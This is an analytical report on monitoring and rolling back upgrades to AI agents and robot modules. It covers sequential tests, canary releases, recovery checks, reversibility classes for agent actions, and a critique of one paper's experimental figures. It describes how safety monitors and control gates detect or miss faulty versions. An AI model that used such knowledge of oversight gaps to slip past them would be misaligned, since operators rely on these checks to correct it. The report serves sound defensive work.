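| Change | Error rates | Episodes if the old rate is known | Episodes per version if both are measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies rise from 5% to 18% | 5% false alarms, 80% detection | 28 | 74 |
| Anomalies rise from 5% to 18% | 1% false alarms, 90% detection | 60 | 155 |
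| Success falls from 68% to 60% | 5% false alarms, 80% detection | 218 | 445 |
| Success falls from 68% to 60% | 1% false alarms, 90% detection | 459 | 935 |

Detecting the fall in success takes 218 grasps, about eight times as many as the 28 needed to detect the rise in anomalies. A robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day reaches 218 in about five hours, but one that makes 20 a day needs 11 days. Some harm also occurs before monitoring detects the regression. At an anomaly rate of 18%, 28 grasps contain about five anomalies, which may be acceptable if a grip slips but not if payments go to the wrong account.

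These figures apply to independent episodes. If a batch of unusually slippery objects causes several anomalies in a row, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

Qin and colleagues report how often rollbacks worked in their simulation, but not how many episodes the monitor took to detect a regression or how often it flagged a sound version. So their results can't show whether the monitor is fast or accurate.

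### Why repeated looking raises false alarms

The error rates in the table apply only if the operator checks the results once. Someone watching a live system will want to check every hour, and each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. With a standard two-sided test set to a 5% false-alarm rate, five evenly spaced checks of the accumulating data raise the rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%.

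*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix's release system used tests that were valid only if the results were checked once, but developers ran them repeatedly to find problems early. Checking only once, at the end, would let a severe regression continue to cause harm until then.

A sequential test lets the operator check the results any number of times. A simple one for the anomaly example starts with a score of 1. Each episode with an anomaly multiplies the score by 3.6 (0.18/0.05), because an anomaly is 3.6 times as likely at the higher rate. Each clean episode multiplies it by 0.86 (0.82/0.95). The operator raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

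If the true anomaly rate is still 5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it. The alarm comes after roughly 30 episodes on average if the rate has risen to 18%, and after about six if it has risen to 50%, so the test stops a very bad version much sooner than a fixed sample of 28 would.

This score is slow to detect a version that starts well and deteriorates later. After 100 episodes at the old anomaly rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.0005. If the rate then rises to 18%, the alarm takes about another 100 episodes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for a change at an unknown time, which suits this case better. A classic method for this, the cumulative sum, amounts to never letting the score fall below 1, so earlier good episodes can't delay the alarm by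 pushing the score down. However, the operator gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. Monitoring that runs indefinitely will eventually produce one, and the operator can only choose how rare they should be.

### Canary release

Lindon and colleagues describe a form of canary release in which the system randomly assigns users to the two versions. Both versions then run under the same conditions, so a lasting difference between their results comes from the version and not from a busy week or a new kind of customer.

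Unlike a shadow deployment, a canary release lets the new version act. The customer with two recent orders would see and answer the new version's question, so the operator would learn whether asking it helps. However, the new version's mistakes also reach real people.

Giving the new version a small share of the traffic limits that harm but slows detection. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and gives the new version 1% of them, or 100. The old version handles enough requests to measure its rates almost exactly, so the smaller figures in the table apply. The rise in anomalies would take less than a day to detect, and the fall in success a little over two days.

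An operator with a single robot arm could get much the same comparison by switching between the versions at random from one task to the next, if switching is quick and safe.

### Would a canary promote the faulty gripper?

Qin and colleagues argue that an ordinary canary release would promote version 1.3 of the gripper because it would measure only response time and error rate. They add that such checks would miss any upgrade that complies with every rule but suits the system badly.

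But a canary release can track measures other than those two. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes canaries that count both errors and successful actions, such as a user signing in or starting a video. An operator who counted anomalies would need only 28 to 74 grasps with version 1.3 to detect the problem, depending on how much data the old version supplied.

Canaries can also detect changes that don't affect the average. Lindon and colleagues give the example of a release that keeps the average delay before a video starts the same but makes a few viewers wait much longer, which Netflix's engineers consider a severe regression. Their tests therefore compare the whole distribution of delays. When developers expect a release to have no effect on a measure, the tests can flag any difference. Such a test of gripping force would quickly find a 40% increase, though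 someone would still have to decide whether the increase was a fault.

The damaged recovery procedure is harder to detect, because a canary provides evidence about recovery only when a grasp fails. Suppose one grasp in 20 fails, and recovery used to work 90% of the time but now works 60% of the time. An alarm set to go off at four or more failed recoveries in 13 attempts would have a false-alarm rate of about 3% and would detect the change about 83% of the time. But 13 attempts would take about 260 grasps, and by then the robot would probably have dropped several objects or gotten them stuck. A sandbox test can make 13 grasps fail on purpose, before a failed recovery can do any harm.

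Qin and colleagues are therefore right about canaries that use a web service's default measures, but wrong if they mean all canaries. Their example better supports choosing the measures carefully and testing recovery before activation.

### A bad version or a changed world

When results get worse after an upgrade, the cause may be a change in the environment rather than the new version. In that case, the old version would do badly too. The tests of the monitor by Qin and colleagues have this problem. They activated a new version and then added sensor noise, delays or a different spread of objects. These changes would also affect the old version, which may be why task success recovered only partially after a rollback.

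Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, built a framework that separates these cases for models that make predictions on a stream of data. It matches three responses to three situations:

- If the world has changed, the system retrains the model.
- If something seems wrong but the evidence is too thin for retraining, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.
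- If a retrained model turns out worse than its predecessor, or faulty data arrive while it is on trial, the system rolls back.

Faulty data can look just like a real change in the environment. If a sensor starts reporting in the wrong units, the model's accuracy falls, and retraining on those readings would teach it the error.

The framework has five states. In the normal "serving" state, the current model handles everything. The system retrains only if a detector has found a change, labels (the correct answers, which arrive late) are available for at least 70% of the training data, and accuracy has fallen far enough.

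The new model then enters the first canary state, where it receives 20% of the cases until 300 of them have labels. In the second canary state, it receives all cases until 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions that nobody uses. The system rolls back if the new model falls behind the old one by more than a set margin, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives faulty data.

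A new model that survives both canaries must also show some evidence of being better. The test uses only the cases where exactly one of the two models was right:

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

Here a is the number of cases that only the new model got right, and b is the number that only the old model got right. The new model stays active only if z is at least 1. If a is 30 and b is 20, z is (30 − 20)/√(30 + 20), or about 1.41, so the new model stays. If a is 27 and b is 23, z is about 0.57, so the old model is restored.

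The last two states are holds that follow a rollback. If a quality failure caused the rollback, the system blocks retraining for a fixed time unless accuracy collapses. If faulty data caused it, the system blocks retraining even if accuracy collapses, but ends the hold early once 200 cases in a row look clean.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested this on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors, and compared it with six simpler policies. Each policy gained a point for every correct prediction and lost points for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

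The framework did not perform best overall. When one retrain counted as no more than one wrong prediction, the best score on every stream went to a policy that retrained on a schedule or at every detected change, apart from ties on a stream with no real change. The framework beat both of those policies and a policy of doing nothing on four streams, but only when a retrain counted as much more. Depending on the stream, this advantage began when a retrain counted as 41 to 237 wrong predictions and ended at about 960 to 2,000, where doing nothing became better.

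Rollback performed poorly in testing. On a stream of 539,000 predictions from flight data with subtle corruption, the framework rolled back about nine times per run. It scored about 25,800 points less than a policy that retrained at every detected change and never rolled back. Removing the canary states, and rollback with them, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining required few resources.

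Sadeghian and colleagues explain that the canary rejected many retrained models that would have helped. Their rule also compares the models at several points without correcting for the repeated comparisons, which they acknowledge causes extra rollbacks. The cycle is also slow, taking about 6,400 cases from the start of a change to collect labels, retrain and pass both canaries. On one stream, conditions changed again every 2,253 cases.

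These results show that a gate can do more harm than it prevents if most updates are good and mistakes do little damage. They don't show that canaries are a bad idea for agents. In the experiment, every mistake carried a one-point penalty, so a bad model could do only limited damage. An agent that can send payments or delete files may do far more harm in one step.

One result favours separating the causes of a rollback. Sadeghian and colleagues built a data stream in which faulty data ended shortly before a real change began. In all 30 runs, a fixed waiting period was still blocking retraining when the change began, while a hold that ends when the data look clean had already released the system. Accuracy was 67.0% with that hold and 62.5% with the fixed period. They designed this stream after an earlier test failed to produce the situation, so the result shows that the problem can occur,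 but not how often.

An AI agent's results may also get worse because the supplier has changed the model without notice. An operator can check for this by running a fixed set of requests at regular intervals. If the results get worse while the operator's own software stays the same, a change in customers' requests can't be the reason. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers ran such tests on two consecutive days. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a database function that passed every test on the first day and failed a test of safe encoding on the second. The researchers suspect an unannounced change, but a single failure could also be chance, because a language model's answers vary.

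These comparisons narrow down the cause:

| What the operator finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The new version does worse than the old one on the same traffic | A bad version | Roll back |
| Both versions do worse than before, and the inputs look valid | A changed world | Retrain or revise the agent |
| Both versions do worse, and the inputs look wrong | Faulty data | Repair the data before retraining |
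| An unchanged agent does worse on a fixed set of requests | A change by a supplier | Test the agent again and ask the supplier |

### What monitors miss

A monitor that compares each week with the one before can miss slow deterioration. A success rate that falls by half a point a week loses 26 points in a year. The operator can compare with the rate at activation instead, but small losses still take a long time to confirm. Sadeghian and colleagues calculate that detecting a one-point difference in accuracy between two models scored on the same cases takes between about 1,700 and 6,800 labelled cases, depending on how often the models disagree. These figures assume a lenient false-alarm rate of 16%.

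Rare failures produce too few events for a monitor to detect a change in their rate, as is also true in a sandbox. Some failures, such as deleting the wrong file, are unacceptable even once, so the operator cannot wait for their rate to rise. A single severe event should be enough to trigger a rollback, provided that the system can recognise it.

Some failures are never recorded. The calendar agent that saved an event with nobody invited would count as successful because the service returned no error. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking how often two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. This finds requests that someone should inspect, but it misses a change from a right answer to a wrong one because both versions answered. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the answers as well.

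The number of human interventions can also be misleading. It may fall because the new version is better or because people have stopped checking, as many of the testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code seem to have done.

Qin and colleagues warn that a module can keep succeeding at its task while it moves closer to its limits or becomes harder to recover. An operator can detect the first problem by recording how close each episode came to a limit, not just whether it crossed one. Successful episodes don't show whether recovery still works, so the operator has to test it by periodically making the active version fail under safe conditions.

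## How is rollback kept available, and what can it not undo?

Suppose the monitor shows that a new version of the customer-service agent has refunded 60 customers twice, and the upgrade manager restores the old version. The next customer gets the right amount, but the 60 customers still have the extra money, and the agent's memory may still contain a note from the new version to retry failed refunds until they go through. Engineers use the word "rollback" for restoring the old version, recovering the money and correcting the memory.

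### Three different repairs

Version rollback prevents further harm from the new version but reverses nothing that it did.

Restoring the agent's internal state returns its memory, plans and conversation to an earlier point. This is easy within a single task. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an operator can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later part. Long-term memory is harder to repair, because after storing a bad note the agent may have written others that rely on it.

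Undoing an agent's effects in the world means, for example, recovering money, cancelling a booking or putting down an object. Whether this is possible depends on the action, and often only part of the effect can be reversed.

Qin and colleagues define version rollback as a change to C, the set of active module versions:

C ← (C \ {new version}) ∪ {old version}

Rollback changes nothing outside this set. It does not remove anything that a faulty module caused the agent to record in its episodic memory of past tasks.

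### Taking a version out of service

In a hard rollback, the upgrade manager immediately removes the new version from active use. It reconnects the agent's calls to the old module and repairs call routing if necessary. It also logs what triggered the rollback, how long it took and whether it worked.

Soft demotion sends the new version back to the sandbox or to shadow running, where developers can study what went wrong. Profile demotion keeps the version in service, but only in lower-risk settings. For example, version 1.3 of the gripper might continue in simulation while version 1.2 takes over again in the workspace shared with people.

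The paper's formal list of state changes doesn't fully support demotion. A version in the sandbox or in shadow mode can become "demoted", but an active version can only be rolled back or rejected. Anyone who builds the system from that list would have to add a path from active to demoted.

A robot may also have to change versions while its arm is moving. Qin and colleagues leave this problem to other work, such as LITHE, a system by Lim and Clites that loads new control code into a loop running 1,000 times a second without interrupting it.

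Whichever method the operator chooses, the old version has to take over at least some of the work. Having a copy in the registry is not enough if the agent's environment has changed since that version was replaced. For example, if the calendar service now requires the field name "guests", which the calendar agent's new version uses, rolling back would restore a version that fills in "attendees" and saves events with nobody invited. Rolling back would also reopen any security hole that the new version closed. In such cases, the operator may do better to restrict the new version or stop the agent until a corrected version is ready.

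### Checking recovery before activation

Under recovery-aware admission, the operator needs both good test results and evidence that the system could recover if the candidate failed. This evidence has to come before activation because the new version may make rollback impossible as soon as it starts, for instance by converting a database to a format that the old version can't read.

A robot's ability to recover from failures can matter more than how often it fails. Suppose an old grasping module fails in 5% of grasps and the robot recovers from 90% of those failures, leaving an unrecovered failure in 0.5% of grasps. If a new module fails in only 1% of grasps but the robot can't recover from any of those failures, the number of unrecovered failures doubles.

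Qin and colleagues combine four measures in a recovery-readiness score:

ρ = g(r_rollback, r_fallback, r_abort, r_detect)

The first three measures cover whether the system can return to the old version, switch to another method, or stop safely partway through. The fourth covers whether the monitor can still detect signs of failure, since a new version might stop reporting an error code the monitor relies on.

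The paper doesn't define g or explain how to measure its four inputs, and the choice of g can change the decision. Suppose the three ways of recovering work perfectly and score 1, but the monitor detects only 40% of failures. If g is the average, the result is 0.85, above the 0.80 cut-off that Qin and colleagues use for recovery compatibility, even though no recovery would begin in 60% of failures.

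A better formula would take into account that the three ways of recovering are alternatives, while detection is necessary for all of them. If each measure is a probability and the three alternatives fail independently, one such formula is:

ρ = r_detect × [1 − (1 − r_rollback)(1 − r_fallback)(1 − r_abort)]

In the example, this gives 0.40, and the candidate fails. The independence assumption is still generous, since a jammed arm could defeat all three at once.

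The recovery check has four possible results:

| Result | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Compatible | Activation, if the other checks also allow it |
| Conditionally compatible | Activation within limits, such as simulation only or with a person's approval |
| Fragile | Activation with a rollback ready, according to the main text; shadow running only, according to the seven-line procedure |
| Incompatible | Sandbox tests or review by a person |

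### A recovery routine that no longer works

The gripper shows how a recovery routine can become useless without anyone changing it. In version 1.2, the alignment check measures where the object is before each grasp. Suppose the recovery routine uses that measurement to lower the object, open the fingers and back away along a clear path.

Version 1.3 skips the alignment check. The recovery routine is still installed and listed in the manifest, and its code is the same in both versions. But when a grasp slips, the routine either has no measurement or uses one left over from the previous object. It may then push the object into the edge of the table.

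Only a test that starts from a failed grasp by version 1.3 would find the fault. A test that only confirms that the routine exists would pass, and so would a test that starts the routine from a carefully prepared position, because the tester has supplied the alignment that version 1.3 omits.

Version rollback still works here, but the robot can no longer return to a safe physical state. A single rollback measure could hide this, so an operator should score version rollback and physical recovery separately.

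The paper lists other reasons why an existing rollback path may fail, including corrupted state, mismatched dependencies and a trigger that comes too late.

### The recovery check was never put to the test

The experiment was supposed to include candidates that damaged recovery, for example by removing the means of rolling back, breaking a fallback path or producing failures the watcher couldn't recognise. The published scores cover the marginal candidates instead.

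The lowest recovery score in the table is 0.97. The cut-off was 0.80, and it rose only to 0.88 when Qin and colleagues raised every cut-off by 10%. On these scores, the recovery check rejected no candidates at any setting, so removing it would not have changed any screening decision. The paper's estimate that rollback would succeed less often without this check therefore isn't based on candidates that had clearly lost the ability to roll back.

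The sandbox results provide some indirect evidence. The sandbox detected six cases of degraded recovery per seed, which may have been the marginal candidates, since two designs in each of three modules make six. If so, it detected a slight loss of recovery in candidates that the compatibility check had passed.

Qin and colleagues also report in the text that one marginal candidate lowered the readiness score from 0.82 to 0.76, which they describe as within the tolerance. A minimum readiness score of 0.80 would have stopped this candidate. The table gives both marginal designs a recovery score of 0.97, so the recovery score can't be the readiness score itself. It may measure how little readiness changed.

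### What happened when conditions changed after activation

In the tests that disturbed the simulation after an upgrade, Qin and colleagues made 12 rollback attempts under each of four kinds of drift, or 48 per random seed. With five seeds, that makes 240 attempts, and the reported percentages match these counts:

| Kind of drift | Successful rollbacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 47 of 60 | 78.3% |
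| A different spread of objects | 48 of 60 | 80.0% |
| Delayed movements | 49 of 60 | 81.7% |
| All three together | 47 of 60 | 78.3% |
| Total | 191 of 240 | 79.6% |

The abstract gives the total as 79.8%, but no whole number of successes out of 240 produces that figure.

Qin and colleagues' experiment can't show that any kind of drift is harder than another, because the success rates differ by only one or two rollbacks out of 60. They call the combined drift the hardest condition, with the most variation between seeds, but in their table it has the same success rate as sensor noise and the least variation of the four conditions.

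A rollback counted as successful if it returned the system to a safe, working state. In 49 cases it didn't, and the paper doesn't explain why. The old module may have failed to take over, or it may have taken over and then performed poorly under the same noise or delay. A better rollback mechanism would help with the first problem, but if neither version can work safely under those conditions, the robot should stop.

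A failed rollback doesn't necessarily cause an accident, and Qin and colleagues report that unsafe continuation stayed low after rollback. But operators can't count on rollback to succeed every time. If each attempt independently has a 79.6% chance of success, the chance that five in a row succeed is 32%.

The simulation also left out much of the difficulty. PyBullet can restore an earlier state instantly, but a real arm has to travel back to a safe position, perhaps while holding an object or pressing against a surface. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The success rate on a real robot could well be lower. Online monitoring took about 2 milliseconds per rollback attempt in the faster of the two simulated environments, but the results don't include recovery time, which they had planned to measure.

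### Which actions leave a way back

Software agents don't have to move an arm, but they can do things that no program can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five Reversibility Classes for agents' actions. An action allows exact restoration only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or agent responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help.
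3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The classes run from actions with no effect to actions that are irreversible. The examples here are invented:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up an order | Act freely |
| R1: restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
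| R2: compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoking a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Emailing the customer list to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

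The 60 duplicate refunds would be R3 at best, because the company needs the customers or their banks to return the money.

Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools from 20 servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they placed 115 (57%) in R4. These labels are open to dispute, since Sufi later rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system and 75 of those ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were higher. One source of disagreement was whether to count the possibility that an outsider had noticed the change.

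The classes could also make the recovery check more concrete. An operator could compare the classes of the actions that the old and new versions take. When the file-tidying module moves documents to the trash, the action is R1 as long as the trash keeps them. If the new version deletes them permanently without a backup, the action becomes R4. The upgrade manager could then refuse the new version or require a backup before each deletion. Waghmare and Sufi did not test this use of the classes.

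### When an undo destroys later work

A saved copy can restore a file exactly and still do damage if someone has worked on the file since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit changed back by three methods, using four test texts. All three worked when nobody had touched the file after the agent. With later edits, the results were the same for every text:

| Method | A colleague has since edited another paragraph | A colleague has since edited the same line |
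|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | Erases the colleague's edit | Erases the colleague's edit |
| Put back the copy only if the file hasn't changed | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions, using the saved copy | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Leaves the file alone |

Where a method left the file alone, the agent's mistake also remained, and a person had to sort it out.

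Git, which many programmers use to record versions of their files, produced similar problems. Waghmare and Sufi had classed a commit as R1 because a soft reset command can undo it. In ordinary cases, the reset restored everything they measured. But if the agent committed while a merge of two lines of work was pending, the reset did not restore the files that record the merge. And if a colleague later added another commit, going back one step removed that commit and left the agent's in place.

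The same conflict arose in a small database. The agent created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. A test that compared only the original and final states would have scored this as a perfect recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such damage occurs. They do give an operator another reason to detect a bad upgrade early, because the longer the new version runs, the more later work depends on what it did and the less useful an old copy becomes.

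### Compensating for what the agent did

When an operator can't restore the earlier state, a further action may make up for the first, which engineers call compensation. For example, the company can ask for its money back, or cancel a booking and pay the fee.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's actions and pairs them with actions that undo them. If a task fails beyond repair, the system runs the undo actions in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent that has ordered a replacement and then booked a courier for it should cancel the courier before the order.

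Compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reserves the last item in stock and another tells a customer it is on the way. Cancelling the reservation would make the second agent's message false. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. It also recommends deciding in advance which actions allow compensation and requiring explicit permission for those that don't, such as sending an email.

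Research on undoing agents' effects is scarce. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks in *Always-On Agents* (2026), and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. That count combines restoring a memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an external effect such as a payment. The survey gives no separate figure for external effects, but describes their rollback as rarer still. Ding and colleagues also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey covers published research, so companies may have methods that it doesn't include.

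### Choosing where to resume

Restoring an agent's internal state can itself cause harm. For example, if an agent crashes after paying an invoice and the operator restores a copy saved before the payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. The payment service might not detect the duplicate, because a language model can word or structure the second request slightly differently.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes recovery systems that keep a separate log of the effects an agent has released. After a restore, the system can consult the log instead of repeating those effects. The operator must still check with the outside service, since a request that timed out may or may not have gone through.

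The newest saved state may be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the newest state a system has saved from the newest state it is allowed to use. In the paper's example, an agent saves an approved draft and later an experimental draft that fails a required check. If a tool then breaks down, a system that restores the newest copy will resume from the rejected draft.

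Researchers compared two rollback rules in four scripted tests and 20 tests with documents written by a language model. Restoring the newest copy brought back the rejected draft in all 24 tests, while restoring the newest copy that had passed the checks brought back the approved draft in all 24. The way the researchers set up the rules and drafts guaranteed this result.

Both rules restored their chosen copy exactly, and both led to a final result that passed its check, because a later step repaired the rejected draft. Someone who looked only at the final result could not have told that the agent had resumed from the wrong place. In the tests with model-written documents, the final check covered only one protected item, such as a heading or a number, so other faults from the rejected draft could have survived unnoticed.

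Sometimes the agent should not resume. In a separate experiment, Zhang and Liu ran 36 trials in which their system had to decide whether to continue. In 12 trials the approval of the saved state had expired, and in another 12 an outside effect was still unresolved. The system correctly refused to continue in all 24 and correctly continued in the other 12. Zhang and Liu supplied the facts and rules, so the result shows that a system can enforce such a decision, but not that it can discover the facts itself.

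The rollback formula that Qin and colleagues use always returns a module to the version immediately before the current one. If a fault has built up over several upgrades, that version may be nearly as bad, and the operator may need an older one.

### Data that the old version can't use

After a rollback, the old version may misread data that the new version wrote. Suppose the old customer-service agent records each refund as "paid" or "unpaid", and the new version adds a third value, "partly paid". When the old version is restored, it doesn't recognise that value, treats the refund as unpaid and sends the full amount, so the rollback itself causes an overpayment.

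Restoring a database backup from before the upgrade doesn't solve this, because it would remove the record of every refund made since then, and the old version might pay them all again. The operator could convert each "partly paid" entry into something the old version understands, but the old format has no place for the amount already paid.

Under the technical guide in *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, the operator records the current software, configuration and database state before an upgrade, and confirms that the backup is readable and the old version is still available. If some existing data can't be converted, the release stops. If an irreversible conversion has already happened, the operator has to pause all database writes and follow a recovery plan, because "replacing only the binary [the program file] is insufficient".

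An operator can also keep both formats for a while. The new version would write "partly paid" in a new field and keep filling the old field with a value that prevents another automatic refund. Before activation, a tester can check whether rollback would leave a usable system by running the old version on data that the new version has written in the sandbox.

Changing the embedding model can make an agent's memory unusable in a less visible way. Many agents use this model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find relevant memories by searching for stored lists close to that of the current question. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) explains that lists from two different embedding models are not comparable, even if they have the same length. If the operator restores the old embedding model after an upgrade, the search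 will return the wrong memories unless the operator also restores the old lists or recalculates them from the stored text. Replacing only the model that reads the memories doesn't cause this problem.

The memories may also be wrong. If the new version saved a note to keep repeating failed refunds, the old version may read that note and do the same. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that logs every change and can return the whole memory to a chosen earlier version. Returning it to the day before the upgrade would remove the bad note, but it would also remove a new delivery address that a customer gave the day after the upgrade.

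Labelling each note with the version that wrote it would let the operator review only the suspect ones. But the agent may already have copied a bad note into a summary without its label. Ding and colleagues describe the same difficulty with deleting personal data, which can survive in summaries, embeddings and saved prompts after the original is deleted. To remove the refund note completely, the operator would need a record of everything the agent had derived from it.

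## Which stage is responsible for which protection?

The main experiment by Qin and colleagues shows what the whole pipeline achieves compared with never upgrading the robot arm or installing every new candidate immediately. These are the averages for the sixth and last round over 15 random seeds, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Strategy | Task success | Unsafe activation rate | Policy violation rate |
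|---|---|---|---|
| Static (no upgrades) | 65.5% ± 2.8 | 0% | 10.2% ± 2.2 |
| Naïve upgrade | 72.9% ± 11.9 | 60.0% ± 49.0 | 28.2% ± 25.8 |
| Governed upgrade | 67.4% ± 5.4 | 0% | 9.4% ± 4.6 |

The unsafe activation rate is the share of activated candidates that lead to unsafe execution. The policy violation rate is the share of task attempts in which the robot breaks a rule or comes close to breaking one. The static arm activates nothing, so its unsafe activation rate is 0%. A low rate is therefore an achievement only if the system also accepts useful upgrades.

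### Why the unsafe activation rate varies by 49 points

A standard deviation of 49 points looks alarming, but it follows from the design of the experiment. Each round brings one candidate, so naïve upgrade activates one version per round, and that version either leads to unsafe execution or doesn't. A run can therefore end only at 0% or 100%. Nine runs at 100% and six at 0% give an average of 60%, with a standard deviation of:

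√(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49

This matches the reported figure exactly.

The 60% unsafe activation rate mostly reflects the mix of candidates. Of the 42 candidates, 24 (57%) are faulty, so a strategy that installs whatever arrives would end with a faulty one in about 8.6 of 15 runs. If only one candidate in ten had been faulty, the rate would probably have been near 10%. An operator can't use the 60% as a forecast without knowing how often their own developers produce faulty versions.

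Qin and colleagues describe unsafe activation under naïve upgrade as escalating, and report that it reached 100% in round 4. But it was 60% in round 6, and 40% (two of five runs) in the set they used for a later comparison. These changes look more like chance in which candidates came up than a steadily growing danger.

The difference between naïve and governed upgrade is more certain. The nine runs that differed in unsafe activation all differed in the same direction, and the reported p-values are 0.003 for unsafe activation and 0.016 for policy violations. Qin and colleagues call the violation result marginal after correcting for three tests. It is still significant under the Holm–Bonferroni correction they name, because the second-smallest of three p-values only has to be below 0.025.

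### How much of the improvement governance kept

Naïve upgrade raised task success from 65.5% with no upgrades to 72.9%, a gain of 7.4 percentage points. Governed upgrade raised it to 67.4%, a gain of 1.9 points. That is about a quarter of the naïve gain, although Qin and colleagues write that governance preserves most of the benefit.

Even the 1.9-point difference is uncertain. With 15 runs per strategy and the spreads in the table, its standard error is about 1.6 points, so governed upgrade may not have improved on the original modules.

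Qin and colleagues acknowledge a probable "cost of governance" of about 5.5 points relative to naïve upgrade. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.094), and they estimate that settling it would take 25 to 30 seeds. They consider the loss acceptable in return for a 60-point fall in unsafe activation. That is a reasonable judgement for a machine that could injure someone, but it is different from claiming that governance keeps most of the benefit.

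The comparison may also make governance look worse than it is. Some faulty candidates can raise task success, for instance by moving more aggressively, and a good gate should reject them and lose that part of the 7.4 points. But the pipeline may have refused many good upgrades too, as the experiment with three deployment profiles suggests. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a fourth strategy that activates every benign candidate and no faulty one. The gap between that strategy and governed upgrade would measure the task success lost to the pipeline's mistakes.

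### Removing one control at a time

Qin and colleagues also estimated what would happen without each control, which researchers call an ablation. Besides task success, unsafe activation and policy violations, they report three measures:

- The interception rate is the share of faulty candidates that the pipeline stops, demotes or rolls back before or shortly after activation.
- The false accept rate is the share of faulty candidates that it wrongly activates. Here the figures fit that definition, unlike in the experiment with three profiles.
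- The rollback success rate is the share of triggered rollbacks that restore safe operation.

The averages over five seeds are:

| Variant | Interception | False accepts | Unsafe activation | Task success | Rollback success | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.7% | 79.6% | 8.0% |
| Without shadow deployment | 66.7% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 67.2% | 74.1% | 10.4% |
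| Without the recovery check | 70.8% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 67.5% | 58.3% | 9.2% |
| Without online monitoring | 62.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 66.8% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Without rollback | 75.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 66.2% | 4.2% | 11.8% |
| Without the sandbox | 58.3% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 13.1% |
| Static checks only | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 65.8% | 41.7% | 15.6% |
| Naïve upgrade | 0.0% | 100.0% | 40.0% | 72.9% | Not applicable | 20.5% |

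The variant without the recovery check can still roll back, but it doesn't check before activation whether a rollback would work. The "static checks only" variant keeps the interface and policy checks and drops the later controls.

In every row except naïve upgrade, the interception and false-accept rates add up to 75%. The other six of the 24 faulty candidates are neither intercepted nor activated. They are presumably the marginal candidates, which Qin and colleagues say the later stages caught. But if so, the full pipeline's interception rate should be 100% by the paper's definition.

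### Keeping unsafe versions out

Removing the sandbox does the most harm, raising unsafe activation from 0% to 12.5% and letting the pipeline activate four of the 24 faulty candidates. Removing online monitoring raises unsafe activation to 10.4%.

Monitoring begins only after activation, so it can't prevent a version from being activated. It still affects the unsafe activation rate because an activation counts as unsafe only if unsafe execution follows, and the monitor can withdraw the version first. Rollback matters for the same reason. Without rollback, the table shows no false accepts but 8.3% unsafe activation, so the unsafe versions were probably good candidates that deteriorated when conditions changed and then could not be replaced.

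The ranking of sandbox and monitoring is uncertain, because their unsafe activation rates differ by only 2.1 points and each rate varies by about 2 points between seeds.

Research on software agents also supports testing before admission. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) studies agents that write new skills for themselves, and removes checks one at a time from the gate that admits those skills. The most useful check replays tasks held back for testing, much like a sandbox. Removing it lowered performance by 10 percentage points, because the gate then admitted skills that read well but made the agent less successful. Removing a check for invented or contradictory advice lowered it by 4 points.

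The same research found a weakness in testing skills one by one. In one variant, the pool grew from 37 to 58 skills, but the agent's success rate fell by 8 points because skills that had passed their own checks conflicted when used together. The robot pipeline also evaluates one candidate at a time, so an operator with many modules would need to test combinations as well.

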